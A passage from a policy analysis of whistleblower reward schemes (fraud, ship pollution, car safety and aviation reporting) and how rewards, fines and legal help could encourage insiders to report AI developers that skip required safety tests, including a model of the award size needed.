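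*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, compares False Claims Act suits with one another. Federal appeals courts sometimes interpret the Act differently, so a ruling can increase whistleblowers' financial incentives in some states but not in others. After rulings that strengthened the incentives, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlements.

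This is the best evidence that rewards can improve the quality of reports as well as increase their number. If stronger incentives had mainly attracted weak or invented claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share of cases. The study is limited because a company may settle a doubtful case to avoid the expense of a trial, and a ruling that helps whistleblowers may also make the government more confident of winning. Qui tam claimants also need a lawyer, who usually earns a fee only if the case succeeds and so has reason to turn away weak cases. A scheme that accepted reports through a web form would lack this filter.

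Agencies have other evidence about quality, but it is harder to interpret. Whistleblowers were involved in about 42% of the CFTC's enforcement actions in fiscal 2024. That figure may include both investigations that would never have happened without a whistleblower and nearly complete cases to which a whistleblower added a few documents.

The third effect, less fraud, is the most valuable and the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe all the fraud that companies commit. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated it for the SEC programme, which the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created, in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Their comparison group was companies already exposed to similar rewards, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws let whistleblowers sue over fraud against the state. They estimate that the new programme cut the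 likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22% among the companies newly exposed to rewards.

If the estimate is right, rewards prevent a worthwhile amount of fraud, but not most of it. The main doubt is whether fraud would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rewards. Dodd–Frank changed many other rules, and state pension funds do not choose their shares at random. Any measure of accounting fraud must also rely on detected cases or on warning signs in the accounts. A reward programme makes detection more likely, so fraud could appear more common than before, hiding some of the programme's deterrent effect.

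In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Jetson Leder-Luis estimated how much qui tam cases saved Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, through deterrence. For several large cases, he compared spending on the disputed type of treatment or payment with an estimate of what Medicare would have spent without the case. Settlements worth about $1.9 billion were followed by savings of about $19 billion, as other providers also stopped billing in the same way.

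The tenfold return probably does not apply to whistleblower suits in general, because the cases studied were large and successful and concerned practices common enough for a change to be visible in national spending. Some of the savings might also have come from providers becoming afraid to bill for legitimate care. But the study shows that a single report can change the behaviour of companies it never mentioned, an effect that award totals do not capture. An insider's report that one AI developer had skipped a required test might similarly lead other developers to check their own records, if the regulator published the outcome and the penalty was large enough to worry them.

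### Britain's objections and its change of direction

The most influential official case against rewards was a 2014 note on the US programmes, sent to the UK Parliament by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. The two regulators found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that rewards helped only the few people whose information led to large fines, required a complex and expensive system, and could encourage malicious reports or even entrapment. They also feared that rewards would draw reports away from companies' own channels.

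Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo replied in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021) that research contradicted, or gave little support to, several of the regulators' claims. US agencies pay only for information that helps to win a case, so an invented report should earn nothing, and it could expose its author to prosecution. Nyreröd and Spagnolo also compared the programmes' costs with the much larger sums the programmes recovered.

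The regulators were right that few people benefit. The SEC made only 48 awards in fiscal 2025, when it received 27,000 tips, 15,000 of them from people other than the two prolific senders. This weakens the case for rewards as compensation, since most people who suffer for reporting will never receive one. It does less to weaken the case for rewards as an incentive, because a small chance of a large award may still persuade someone to report. The regulators' claim about quality is less well supported, since Dey and colleagues later found that stronger incentives were followed by a larger share of suits that the government thought worth joining. Whether the regulators' warning about cost applies depends on the penalties. The IRS can easily afford its awards and staff, but a programme that collected only a few small fines might not be able to.

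British policy has since moved towards rewards. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme much closer to the American model. It can pay 15–30% of the tax collected when a report leads to the recovery of at least £1.5 million, although payment is discretionary. The IRS says it has been assisting the British programme. As with US tax awards, it may take years to learn how many people the scheme pays, because British tax disputes can also be long.

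Both British models could suit AI. A capped payment, like the one for cartels, can reward important information even when the fine is small. A percentage of the fine offers much more to someone with a valuable career to lose, but only if the fine is large.

### What depends on fraud having a price

In most of these programmes, the violation leaves an identifiable sum to recover. A company that underpays its tax by $10 million still owes that amount when the IRS finds out, plus interest and perhaps penalties. A hospital that overcharges Medicare may have to repay three times the overcharge. A company that skips a safety test owes no comparable debt. It may have saved staff time and released its model a few weeks early, but it has not necessarily caused a loss that a court can measure.

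A legislature can set a fine instead, but a reward tied to a small fine would probably deter much less, because the evidence that rewards deterred fraud comes from laws with penalties that companies had reason to fear. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than two hours' revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year. Even if a bounty made it certain that someone would report a skipped test, the company might find the fine cheaper than a delay. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $150 million, so a whistleblower would receive $15 million if the EU offered a 10% share.

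Large awards also attract lawyers. A lawyer who takes a third of a $5 million award can afford to spend years on a case and lose several others. A third of $300,000 would pay for much less work, especially if the case required experts in evaluating AI models. AI whistleblowers might therefore need free legal help, which fraud programmes have mostly not had to provide because private lawyers take the cases for a share of the award.

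Researchers can also measure success against fraud more easily than success against AI safety violations. Leder-Luis could look for a fall in Medicare spending, and the IRS can add up the tax it collects. If a bounty leads an AI company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, and the model passes, neither spending nor revenue changes. If the model fails and the company fixes it, the company may have prevented an accident. A regulator could count the tests completed and the false records discovered, but it could not reliably estimate the harm avoided.

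The largest difference may be timing. The IRS can take a decade to collect unpaid tax and still recover what the government lost. If a regulator took a decade to prove that a company had skipped a safety test, it could punish the company, but the model would have been in use for years. The SEC takes some account of timing, since it can increase an award when a reported violation is still harming investors. In fiscal 2025 it gave about $2 million to someone who reported a suspected ongoing investment fraud. But it calculates the award from the sanctions it collects.

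## What reporting schemes for ship pollution, car safety and aviation have shown

The United States pays insiders who report pollution from ships or dangerous defects in cars. It pays nothing for aviation reports, but people who report their own mistakes can avoid a penalty. These schemes are a closer match for AI safety reporting than most fraud programmes, because the harm is physical and regulators need technical evidence to prove a violation.

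### Up to half the fine for a ship's crew

MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, requires crews to run the oily water that collects in the engine room through a separator before discharging it, and to log each discharge in an Oil Record Book. Bypassing the separator is cheaper, and far from land nobody outside the crew is likely to notice. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which enforces the treaty in the United States, makes a knowing violation a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* (2018), the court may give up to half the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction.

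The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ship Serial Polluter Ordered to Pay $4 Million for Covering up* describes a typical case. When the cargo ship Iorana arrived in Baltimore in January 2010, a crew member passed a customs inspector a note alleging that the chief engineer had ordered the crew to dump waste oil through a hose that bypassed the separator. The Coast Guard obtained photographs of the 103-foot hose from the crew member's phone. Without them, inspectors might have found little. The hose fed into a system where steam would probably clean away any oil, someone had repainted the pipe fittings to hide the tool marks, and senior officers lied to the Coast Guard.

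The operator, Irika Shipping, pleaded guilty that July. A judge fined it $3 million, ordered it to pay another $1 million for environmental projects, and awarded four crew members $125,000 each.

The pollution charges were about false records. Irika admitted that it had failed to keep accurate oil and garbage record books, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the oil had caused harm. An AI law could similarly punish a false record of a safety test without requiring proof that the model was dangerous.

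Irika also had a compliance programme, which a court had ordered after a similar case in 2007, but the company never told the Iorana's crew about it.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reviewed 100 successful prosecutions under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS) from 1993 to 2017. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) reports that 76 of them depended on whistleblowers. Courts awarded 206 people more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each, from sanctions of more than $270 million.

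The review is good evidence that crews reveal most of the ship pollution that US courts punish, but much weaker evidence that awards make crews report. The Coast Guard may never detect illegal dumping without a crew member's help, so crews would account for most prosecutions even if very few of them ever spoke. Awards have not ended illegal dumping, and The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case* reported new guilty pleas in 2026.

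A large cargo ship usually has a crew of about 20 to 25, of whom perhaps eight work in the engine room. If all 206 recipients came from the 76 whistleblower cases, the average was nearly three per case. Small groups can therefore produce several witnesses, but they don't decide independently. Once one person has spoken, investigators board the ship and question the rest, who must choose between helping and lying to the Coast Guard. In a case that Whistleblower Network News describes, prosecutors credited six crew members with starting the investigation and encouraging others to cooperate.

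Some of the best witnesses to illegal dumping from ships also took part in it. In the U.S. District Court's *Misuga Whistleblower Award* (2021), prosecutors asked for the maximum award, $750,000, for a crew member who had joined in at least one illegal discharge. An AI scheme that excluded everyone who took part in a violation could lose similar witnesses, such as a junior engineer who altered a test record on a manager's orders.

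### Unpredictable awards and shipowners' objections

Judges have wide discretion over the size of an award. The largest in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Total APPS Whistleblower Awards* (2021) is $5.25 million, from a case against Overseas Shipholding. According to Collings's *Memorandum and Order on Motion for Approval of Attorneys Fees*, twelve crew members on several ships shared the money, so they averaged about $440,000 each. In the U.S. District Court's *Chartworld Whistleblower Award* (2021), the claimant asked for up to half of a $900,000 fine, but the court appears to have granted only $25,000.

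The plea agreement can also limit the award, because the court can share only the part of the fine imposed under the Act. The Chartworld defendants agreed to pay $1.8 million, but only $900,000 of that was a fine under the Act. In Maine, a judge rejected a plea agreement that gave the crew nothing, the Portland Press Herald reported. After the parties revised it, a Czech seaman received nearly $250,000 of a $3.2 million fine. An AI law could prevent plea bargaining from reducing the award by basing the award on the whole penalty, whatever offences the company admits.

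Payment can also be slow. In April 2016, the U.S. District Court (2016) was still dealing with a request to award a crew member $925,000 in a case that began in 2011. Prosecutors supported the award but objected to his lawyer's 20% fee.

A whistleblower may suffer retaliation while the case proceeds. In March 2021 a crew member on the Gannet Bulker, anchored near New Orleans, told the Coast Guard through social media that the crew had pumped oily water overboard at night. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste into U.S. Waters*, people on board knew who the whistleblower was, and senior officers wrote false, backdated evaluations to discredit that person. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al* (2026) states that the chief engineer was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and that the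 company was fined $1.75 million in October 2025, more than four years after the crew member contacted the Coast Guard.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eagle Ship Management LLC Plea Agreement* (2025), the company promised to take no position on any whistleblower award unless the government asked it to. This term would be worth copying, because a company that has just paid a fine has an obvious motive to argue that the person who reported it deserves nothing.

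Shipowners and their lawyers argue that the awards lead crews to let pollution continue while they save their evidence for a US port, where it could earn them money. They also worry that an award worth years of wages could tempt someone to stage a violation, and they think it unfair to punish a company for an engineer who broke its rules.

The complaint that crew members wait to report has some merit. The Iorana's crew dumped oil at various times from June to December 2009, and the note didn't reach an inspector until January 2010. But reporting to the chief engineer would have been pointless, since he had given the order. Crew members can also report from sea. According to gCaptain, two weeks before the tanker PS Dream reached New Orleans, someone on board sent the Coast Guard a video of dumping from the ship.

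The danger of staged violations is harder to judge. Stephen Kohn, a partner at the law firm, said that in no reported case was a whistleblower punished for inaccurate information. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully staged violation would look like a genuine one. Irika had rehired a chief engineer convicted in the 2007 case, so it could hardly claim to be the innocent employer of a rogue engineer.

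### One large award for a car engineer

Congress created the car programme through the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act in 2015. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can report serious safety defects and violations of the rules on reporting them. If a report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may pay the whistleblower 10–30% of the money it collects.

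NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* listed only one award as of March 2026. Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identified the recipient as Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer from South Korea. According to NHTSA's award decision, which keeps his name confidential, he raised concerns inside Hyundai, was rebuffed, and in August 2016 brought documents about the company's Theta II engines to NHTSA's office. Parts inside these engines could break and stall the car, and in the worst cases they punctured the engine block and caused a fire.

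Hyundai had already recalled some cars in 2015. Kim's evidence helped NHTSA conclude that the recall was late, that Hyundai had given inaccurate information about the defect, and that the problem affected many other Hyundai and Kia models. He also explained how the Korean parent company made decisions, including the role of an internal quality team. He gave several interviews and kept sending documents for years. Without that kind of help, a regulator might not recognise which of a company's files matter.

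The case took more than five years from his first visit to the award:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Kim goes to NHTSA |
| May 2017 | NHTSA opens two investigations |
| November 2020 | Hyundai and Kia settle |
| January 2021 | The companies pay $81 million |
| November 2021 | NHTSA awards Kim $24.3 million |

Both companies had begun further recalls before the investigations opened in May 2017, so drivers did not have to wait that long. Kim's report may not have caused these recalls, but their timing shows that a safety problem can be corrected long before anyone pays a fine.

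Kim received the maximum share, but of a smaller sum than he wanted. Hyundai and Kia had agreed to penalties of $210 million. NHTSA suspended $73 million on condition that they complied with the settlement, and let them spend another $56 million on safety measures, such as a testing laboratory and better data systems. That left $81 million for NHTSA to collect. Kim asked for 30% of both the $81 million and the $56 million, or $41.1 million in total. NHTSA replied that the law allowed it to pay only from penalties it had collected.

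An AI regulator would face the same conflict. Making a company spend part of its penalty on better safety tests might do more good than sending the money to the Treasury, but under a rule like NHTSA's it would reduce the whistleblower's award. The law could prevent this by including the required spending in the amount on which the award is based.

Congress told NHTSA to write rules for the programme by June 2017, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Innovations in the auto industry are picking up speed*. The agency proposed them in April 2023 and published the final version in December 2024, nine years after the law passed. Kim could collect an award only because Congress had allowed awards before the rules were ready. Any AI whistleblower law should allow this too.

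The programme remains small. NHTSA's *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2024) counted about 300 possible whistleblower submissions since 2015. The agency expected about 50 submissions a year, but only one or two cases a year with penalties large enough for an award. In some past years it had collected no penalty above $1 million.

Even a large penalty may not lead to a whistleblower award. NHTSA announced a $165 million penalty against Ford in November 2024 for recalling cars with defective cameras too late, but as of March 2026 the agency's list of awards included none for that case. Perhaps no insider was involved, or a claim was still pending.

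NHTSA also expected about five people a year to pay a lawyer to check whether a secrecy agreement stopped them from reporting, and it assumed that some of them would then stay silent. It declined to advise them itself because its lawyers do not represent whistleblowers. This strengthens the case for giving AI insiders free legal help.

### Aviation offers protection from penalties

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed.

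The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a confidential reporting programme. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to it. The space agency NASA therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976, and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of what went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts remove names and other identifying information from the reports, sometimes after calling the senders for details. NASA warns the industry about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime, which the system does not cover.

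Someone who files a report can also benefit if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The agency may still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit to hold a licence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

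NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, about 2,000 times as many as NHTSA expects from car-industry whistleblowers. This is weak evidence that protecting reporters works better than paying them, because most aviation reports describe an honest mistake or a hazard, and filing one takes little time and rarely threatens anyone's career.

The reports are very good at revealing confusing procedures, badly designed equipment and near misses. They can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report, and a rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard about the issue. NASA also doesn't verify each account. Above all, the protection does not cover deliberate violations, so it would not help a manager who had decided to skip a safety test.

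A similar system could still be useful for AI. An engineer might discover that a team had tested the wrong version of a model, or that a monitoring tool had failed for a week without anyone noticing. Other companies could learn from such mistakes, but a bounty would be the wrong way to encourage people to report them. The incentive would have to be different, because AI engineers have no licence for a regulator to suspend. The law could instead reduce a company's penalty for honest mistakes it reports quickly, and bar the company from punishing the employee involved.

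### Thirty whistleblowers

The ship and car programmes leave out people who report without any prospect of payment. Most of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had no such prospect. Fraud made up 23% of the cases and safety violations 20%. In one safety case, David Lochridge warned in 2018 that OceanGate's Titan submersible was unsafe. The company fired him, and in 2023 the Titan imploded, killing five people.

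The whistleblowers were typically experienced professionals, with an average age of 45. At least half had a postgraduate degree, and at least a third were executives. Moral motives were the most common, but they were often mixed with others. At least a third held a grudge, and only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, may have acted purely for money.

Retaliation included harassment in 27–37% of cases and unjust dismissal in 20–30%. At least four people received death threats. An award can compensate for lost income, but the people who were threatened also needed physical protection.

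Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. Kim also went to his employer first and then to a regulator. A sample of well-known cases probably exaggerates this pattern, because problems that companies fix after an internal report rarely attract publicity.

Beri and Baker also had to infer motives, usually after researching each case for 90 to 180 minutes. They compared several accounts to guard against flattering stories and left a field blank when they were unsure. Still, 30 cases are too few to show whether safety whistleblowers differ from people who report fraud.

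The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases. When the end date was known, it typically lasted about three years, which gave people time to gather evidence and try more than one channel. A company can skip a safety test and release the model within weeks, so an AI insider may have time for only one report.

### What would carry over to AI developers

The ship programme works because it has a clear rule, physical evidence and a fine. These are only partly present when a developer skips an AI safety test.

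| | Ship pollution | Car safety | Skipped AI safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Use the separator and record every discharge | Report and recall dangerous defects promptly | Run the test, if a law or the company's own framework requires it |
| Evidence | Hoses, photographs, record books | Broken engines, company documents | Missing results, internal messages |
| Fine | Often $1–3 million | $81 million collected from Hyundai and Kia | Up to $1 million in California, or 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU |

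Legislators can supply the clear rule. Ships must keep an Oil Record Book in a standard form, so inspectors know what to ask for and crew members know what counts as a false entry. AI developers could keep a similar record for every required test, with the model version, the date, the result and the names of the people responsible. The car programme is a less suitable model, because NHTSA must first decide whether a defect was dangerous and when the company knew about it.

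A sailor who reports pollution can photograph the hose used to discharge it, and the Coast Guard can then look for that hose on the ship. An engineer who reports that an AI company skipped a safety test has nothing similar to photograph, and copying internal files may trigger security software or lead to a claim for stealing trade secrets. It would be safer for the engineer to tell the regulator where the records should be. The regulator would then need the power to inspect the company's systems before anyone could alter them, and the expertise to understand what it found.

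Ship inspectors also meet potential whistleblowers in person. The Iorana's crew member could hand over a note because an inspector had come aboard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eurobulk Ltd., et al* describes another case in which the Coast Guard heard from a whistleblower while examining the ship. Routine visits to AI companies, with private interviews with randomly chosen staff, would create similar opportunities to report.

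Awards paid from fines, as in ship pollution cases, would transfer least well to AI. The average ship award of $160,000 is almost nine years' pay for a sailor who earns $1,500 a month, but only 8% of what an AI engineer with $2 million in equity at stake could lose. Sailors also often work on contracts of a few months and may never serve with the same officers again, while an AI engineer might expect to work with the same small group of people for their whole career.

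## Setting the size of the reward and finding the money

A reward will persuade an insider to report only if it makes up for the losses they would not accept for the sake of conscience alone. An engineer at a leading AI company could lose about $2 million by reporting, then wait years for an award that may never come. On plausible assumptions, the award would have to be about $21 million. If the whistleblower receives 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $71 million, but California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

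### The award calculation

Suppose an insider expects to lose L by reporting, and would accept M of that loss for moral reasons. Let A be the award, p the chance that the authority pays it, f the lawyer's share, t the wait in years and r the yearly discount rate. The award is large enough if:

A × p × (1 − f) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ ≥ L − M

Pay at AI companies gives a rough idea of L. Ganz and Koch put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on employees' self-reported figures. Equity makes up 44–57% of this, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. An engineer who spent two years out of work and the next three in a job at half the pay would lose about $1.95 million. Losing equity from earlier years would add to the loss. An engineer from abroad might also lose the right to stay in the country, which is hard to value in dollars.

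The main example uses a loss of $2 million, a 20% chance of payment, a 40% legal fee, a five-year wait, a 5% discount rate and no moral motive. All of these except the loss are assumptions, but the programmes described earlier make them reasonable. The SEC granted awards to about 15% of the people whose claims it decided in fiscal 2025, and Kim Gwang-ho waited just over five years for his award in the Hyundai case. The legal fee is fairly high. The award needed is $2 million ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.784), or about $21.3 million.

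| Change to the main example | Award needed | Fine needed at a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.3 million | $71 million |
| 10% chance of payment | $42.5 million | $142 million |
| 50% chance of payment | $8.5 million | $28 million |
| Free lawyer | $12.8 million | $43 million |
| Payment after one year | $17.5 million | $58 million |
| Payment after ten years | $27.1 million | $90 million |
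| Loss of $1 million | $10.6 million | $35 million |
| Engineer would accept $1.5 million of the loss for moral reasons | $5.3 million | $18 million |
| Loss of $1 million, 50% chance, free lawyer, payment after two years | $2.2 million | $7 million |

The chance of payment matters much more than the wait, so an agency that wants to attract reports should prioritize clear rules on who qualifies over faster processing, though both are worth having. The last row combines several improvements, none of them extreme, that together cut the necessary fine by about 90%.

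Even that fine is seven times SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. If California paid 30% of a $1 million penalty, the $300,000 award would be worth about $28,000 to the engineer on the day of the report. A prosecutor might find several violations in one skipped test, but would need 71 to reach the fine in the main example. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $5 billion in revenue is $150 million. If the EU paid awards and the Commission imposed the maximum, a 14% share would be enough.

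The calculation also values a 20% chance of $10 million at $2 million, and most people would not. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same satisfaction. On that assumption, an engineer with $3 million who was certain to lose $2 million of it would need a 20% chance of $242 million to make up for it, after fees and in today's money. An engineer with $10 million would need only a 20% chance of $16 million. Lottery sales show that some people overvalue small chances of a fortune, but someone with a family and a mortgage may not want to bet most of their savings on an agency's decision. A smaller, reliable payment would be worth far more to them than a larger, uncertain one.

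One good report is enough, so a scheme only needs to persuade whoever has the least to lose or the strongest moral motive. That might be someone who has already left the company and sold their shares, or who was planning to leave the industry anyway. The $21 million is therefore best read as the reward needed to persuade a typical engineer with no moral motive.

### Givati's model of the best reward

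The award calculation shows what would make an insider report, but a legislature also wants the company to obey the law. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who may report the violation. The employee suffers some personal harm from reporting. The employee can also make a false report, which has some chance of succeeding.

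In a simplified version, the employer gains g by breaking the law and pays a sanction s if a report succeeds. A true report succeeds with probability a, and a false one with probability b. The employer does not know the employee's personal cost of reporting, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to C. The employee reports if the expected reward is higher than that cost. With a reward of R, the chance of a true report after a violation is therefore aR/C, and the chance of a false report when there was no violation is bR/C.

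An employer who breaks the law therefore faces an expected sanction of s × a²R/C. One who obeys still faces s × b²R/C, because of false reports. Obeying is the better choice if the difference is at least g, which requires:

R ≥ gC ÷ [s(a² − b²)]

Suppose that skipping a test saves a company $5 million, the sanction is $50 million, and the employee's personal cost of reporting could be anything up to $4 million. If true reports succeed half the time and false ones 10% of the time, a reward of about $1.7 million is enough to deter the company. This is much less than $21 million because the mere possibility that the employee has a low personal cost is enough of a deterrent. Either doubling the maximum personal cost or halving the sanction doubles the required reward to about $3.3 million.

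Givati (2017) likewise concludes in *Of Snitches and Riches* that the reward should rise with the violator's gain relative to the sanction, the personal cost to the whistleblower, and the chance that a true report fails. He gives the example of young employees at a start-up, who may need a larger reward than older employees about to retire from a car manufacturer because the younger ones are risking their future careers. Most AI engineers are closer to the start-up employees. He also notes that the SEC and IRS rules for choosing a percentage include none of these factors.

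He concludes that minor violations can need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law usually punishes them less, so deterring the company requires a higher chance of catching it. Programmes that pay a fixed percentage of the fine do the reverse, since a smaller fine produces a smaller award. If the fine is smaller than the company's gain from the violation, as it could be under SB 53, no reward is large enough to deter it.

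In Givati's model, whistleblowers' suffering counts as a harm to society, so if it is very high, the best policy is to offer no reward and tolerate the violation. This matters little for a safety test meant to prevent mass deaths, because a $2 million loss to one engineer is small compared with the possible harm. But it is a good reason not to offer bounties for reporting late paperwork.

False reports limit the size of the reward in a similar way. If false reports succeeded 40% of the time in the example above, the necessary reward would be $4.4 million, and a company that had done nothing wrong would face a 44% chance that its employee reported it. An agency that cannot tell whether a company ran a test should fix that before it offers large awards. When false reports rarely succeed, Givati finds that rewards are better than employing more investigators, because a reward only moves money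 from one person to another, while an investigator's time is used up. This argument is particularly strong in AI, where few people can evaluate a frontier model.

*Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) examines how rewards distort hiring and finds that it is better to base them on the worker's productivity than on the employer's gain from the offence. An AI scheme could approximate this by linking part of the reward to the whistleblower's pay. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising outside rewards at first increases reporting inside the company but eventually reduces it to zero, which is another reason not to make rewards as large as possible.

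The reward must also be smaller than the sanction, as Beri and Baker point out, or the company and the whistleblower could profit by working together. If the fine were $1 million and the award $1.5 million, they could arrange a violation, report it and share the extra $500,000. A leading AI company would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that, but someone could set up a small company to do it. Keeping the reward below the fine rules out the easiest way around SB 53's cap, which would be to leave the fine at $1 million and have the state pay the other $20 million.

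### Whether money drives out moral motives

Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a moral motive. If a reward weakened that motive, M in the award calculation would fall, and a small reward could do more harm than good. In the main example, an engineer who would accept $1.5 million of the loss on moral grounds needs an award of $5.3 million. If being paid made reporting feel mercenary and halved M, the same engineer would need $13.3 million.

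Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, consider employees who report without being offered money, whether to clear their conscience, to do what is best for society, or to punish the employer. They show that how often the authority should act on reports, and how severe the penalty should be, depend on the motive. Generally, the authority should not set the highest possible penalty or pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

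In AI, the most important example may be an engineer who cares about society and thinks that punishing their employer would help a less careful competitor. A fine large enough to cripple the company could keep that engineer silent, while an engineer with a grudge would welcome it. A fine that hurts the company without threatening its survival, combined with an order to run the missing test, would be more likely to suit both engineers.

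*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) is the most detailed laboratory test of rewards. Its 471 participants played managers, employees and members of the public. Each firm had one manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double the firm's shared fund. This also benefited the employees but took $1 from each of six members of the public. Employees said in advance whether they would report the violation. Reporting cost them $2.50 and the manager $7, and some employees were offered a $5 reward.

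Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that the violation had cost them money and whether they could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees who chose to report.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
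| Public aware of its loss, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four situations. It made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew of its loss but could not respond. Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why, and with about 26 employees in each condition, the exception could be partly chance. They had expected paid whistleblowers to worry more about looking greedy, but found no sign that the reward weakened the effect of public approval.

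When a company skips a safety test, usually nothing has visibly gone wrong, so the situation resembles the experiment's cases where the public did not know of its loss. The researchers estimate that exposure to public judgement reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points in those cases. An AI scheme should therefore keep a whistleblower's name confidential unless the whistleblower chooses otherwise. A weakness of the experiment is that a student who gave up $2.50 did not risk a career or a friendship.

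Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, found the opposite effect in a real workplace. He worked with the Afghan education ministry on a confidential phone survey that asked 2,040 school employees which colleagues had been absent. He offered some of them money for each absence they reported. He promised some that the ministry would never see their answers, and told others that the ministry might see them and gave examples of the penalties their colleagues could face.

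| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues could be punished | 15% | 10% |
| Colleagues could not be punished | 6% | 12% |

Money therefore discouraged reports that could hurt a colleague and encouraged harmless ones. Fiorin thinks this happened because people objected to being paid to harm their peers, and a later survey supports this explanation. About 42% of employees thought unpaid reporting of absences was wrong, while 69% had reservations about paid reporting. The reward backfired only in schools where most employees opposed paid reporting. It did not make reports less accurate.

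This is the best evidence for crowding out, since the colleagues and the possible penalties were real. But the Afghan employees reported individual teachers, often in small communities, whereas an AI engineer would report a company, which would pay the fine itself. The engineer may still feel that a report harms colleagues who hold the company's shares. If the law also fined individual engineers, paid reporting would be much closer to what Fiorin studied. Personal penalties can start a race to confess, as described earlier, but they may also make taking the money feel like a betrayal. Limiting them to senior managers would reduce this problem.

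*Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, another experiment, also found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in some contexts, but most experiments find that money encourages it. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier (2023), *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, as a review of this evidence, but it is mainly an experiment on protection with a short summary of earlier work. Wallmeier concludes that rewards generally make people more willing to report, and names Fiorin's study as the exception. This fairly describes the studies he covers, but only Fiorin's took place outside a laboratory.

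A scheme could also make the reward feel less mercenary. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that rewards that benefit others made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. Their experiment concerned programmes inside companies, but a government scheme could also let whistleblowers direct any part of an award to a charity. This would cost nothing extra and might appeal to engineers who do not want to look as if they betrayed their colleagues for money. Cash should remain available, since whistleblowers who lose their jobs may need it for living expenses.

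### The case for more than 30%

Beri and Baker base their call for a share above 30% on Givati's results. A company or a country could gain a great deal by breaking an AI rule that slowed it down, and a whistleblower could lose a great deal by reporting the violation. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The argument is sound, but raising the share has a limited effect. Raising it from 30% to 50% would cut the fine needed in the main example from $71 million to $43 million. With a fine of $1 million, even a 90% share would be worth only about $85,000 to the engineer on the day of the report. Larger fines would help more, because they increase the award and give the company more reason to obey the law. For the few researchers who could earn $100 million elsewhere in the industry, no realistic award would make up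 for being shut out of it.

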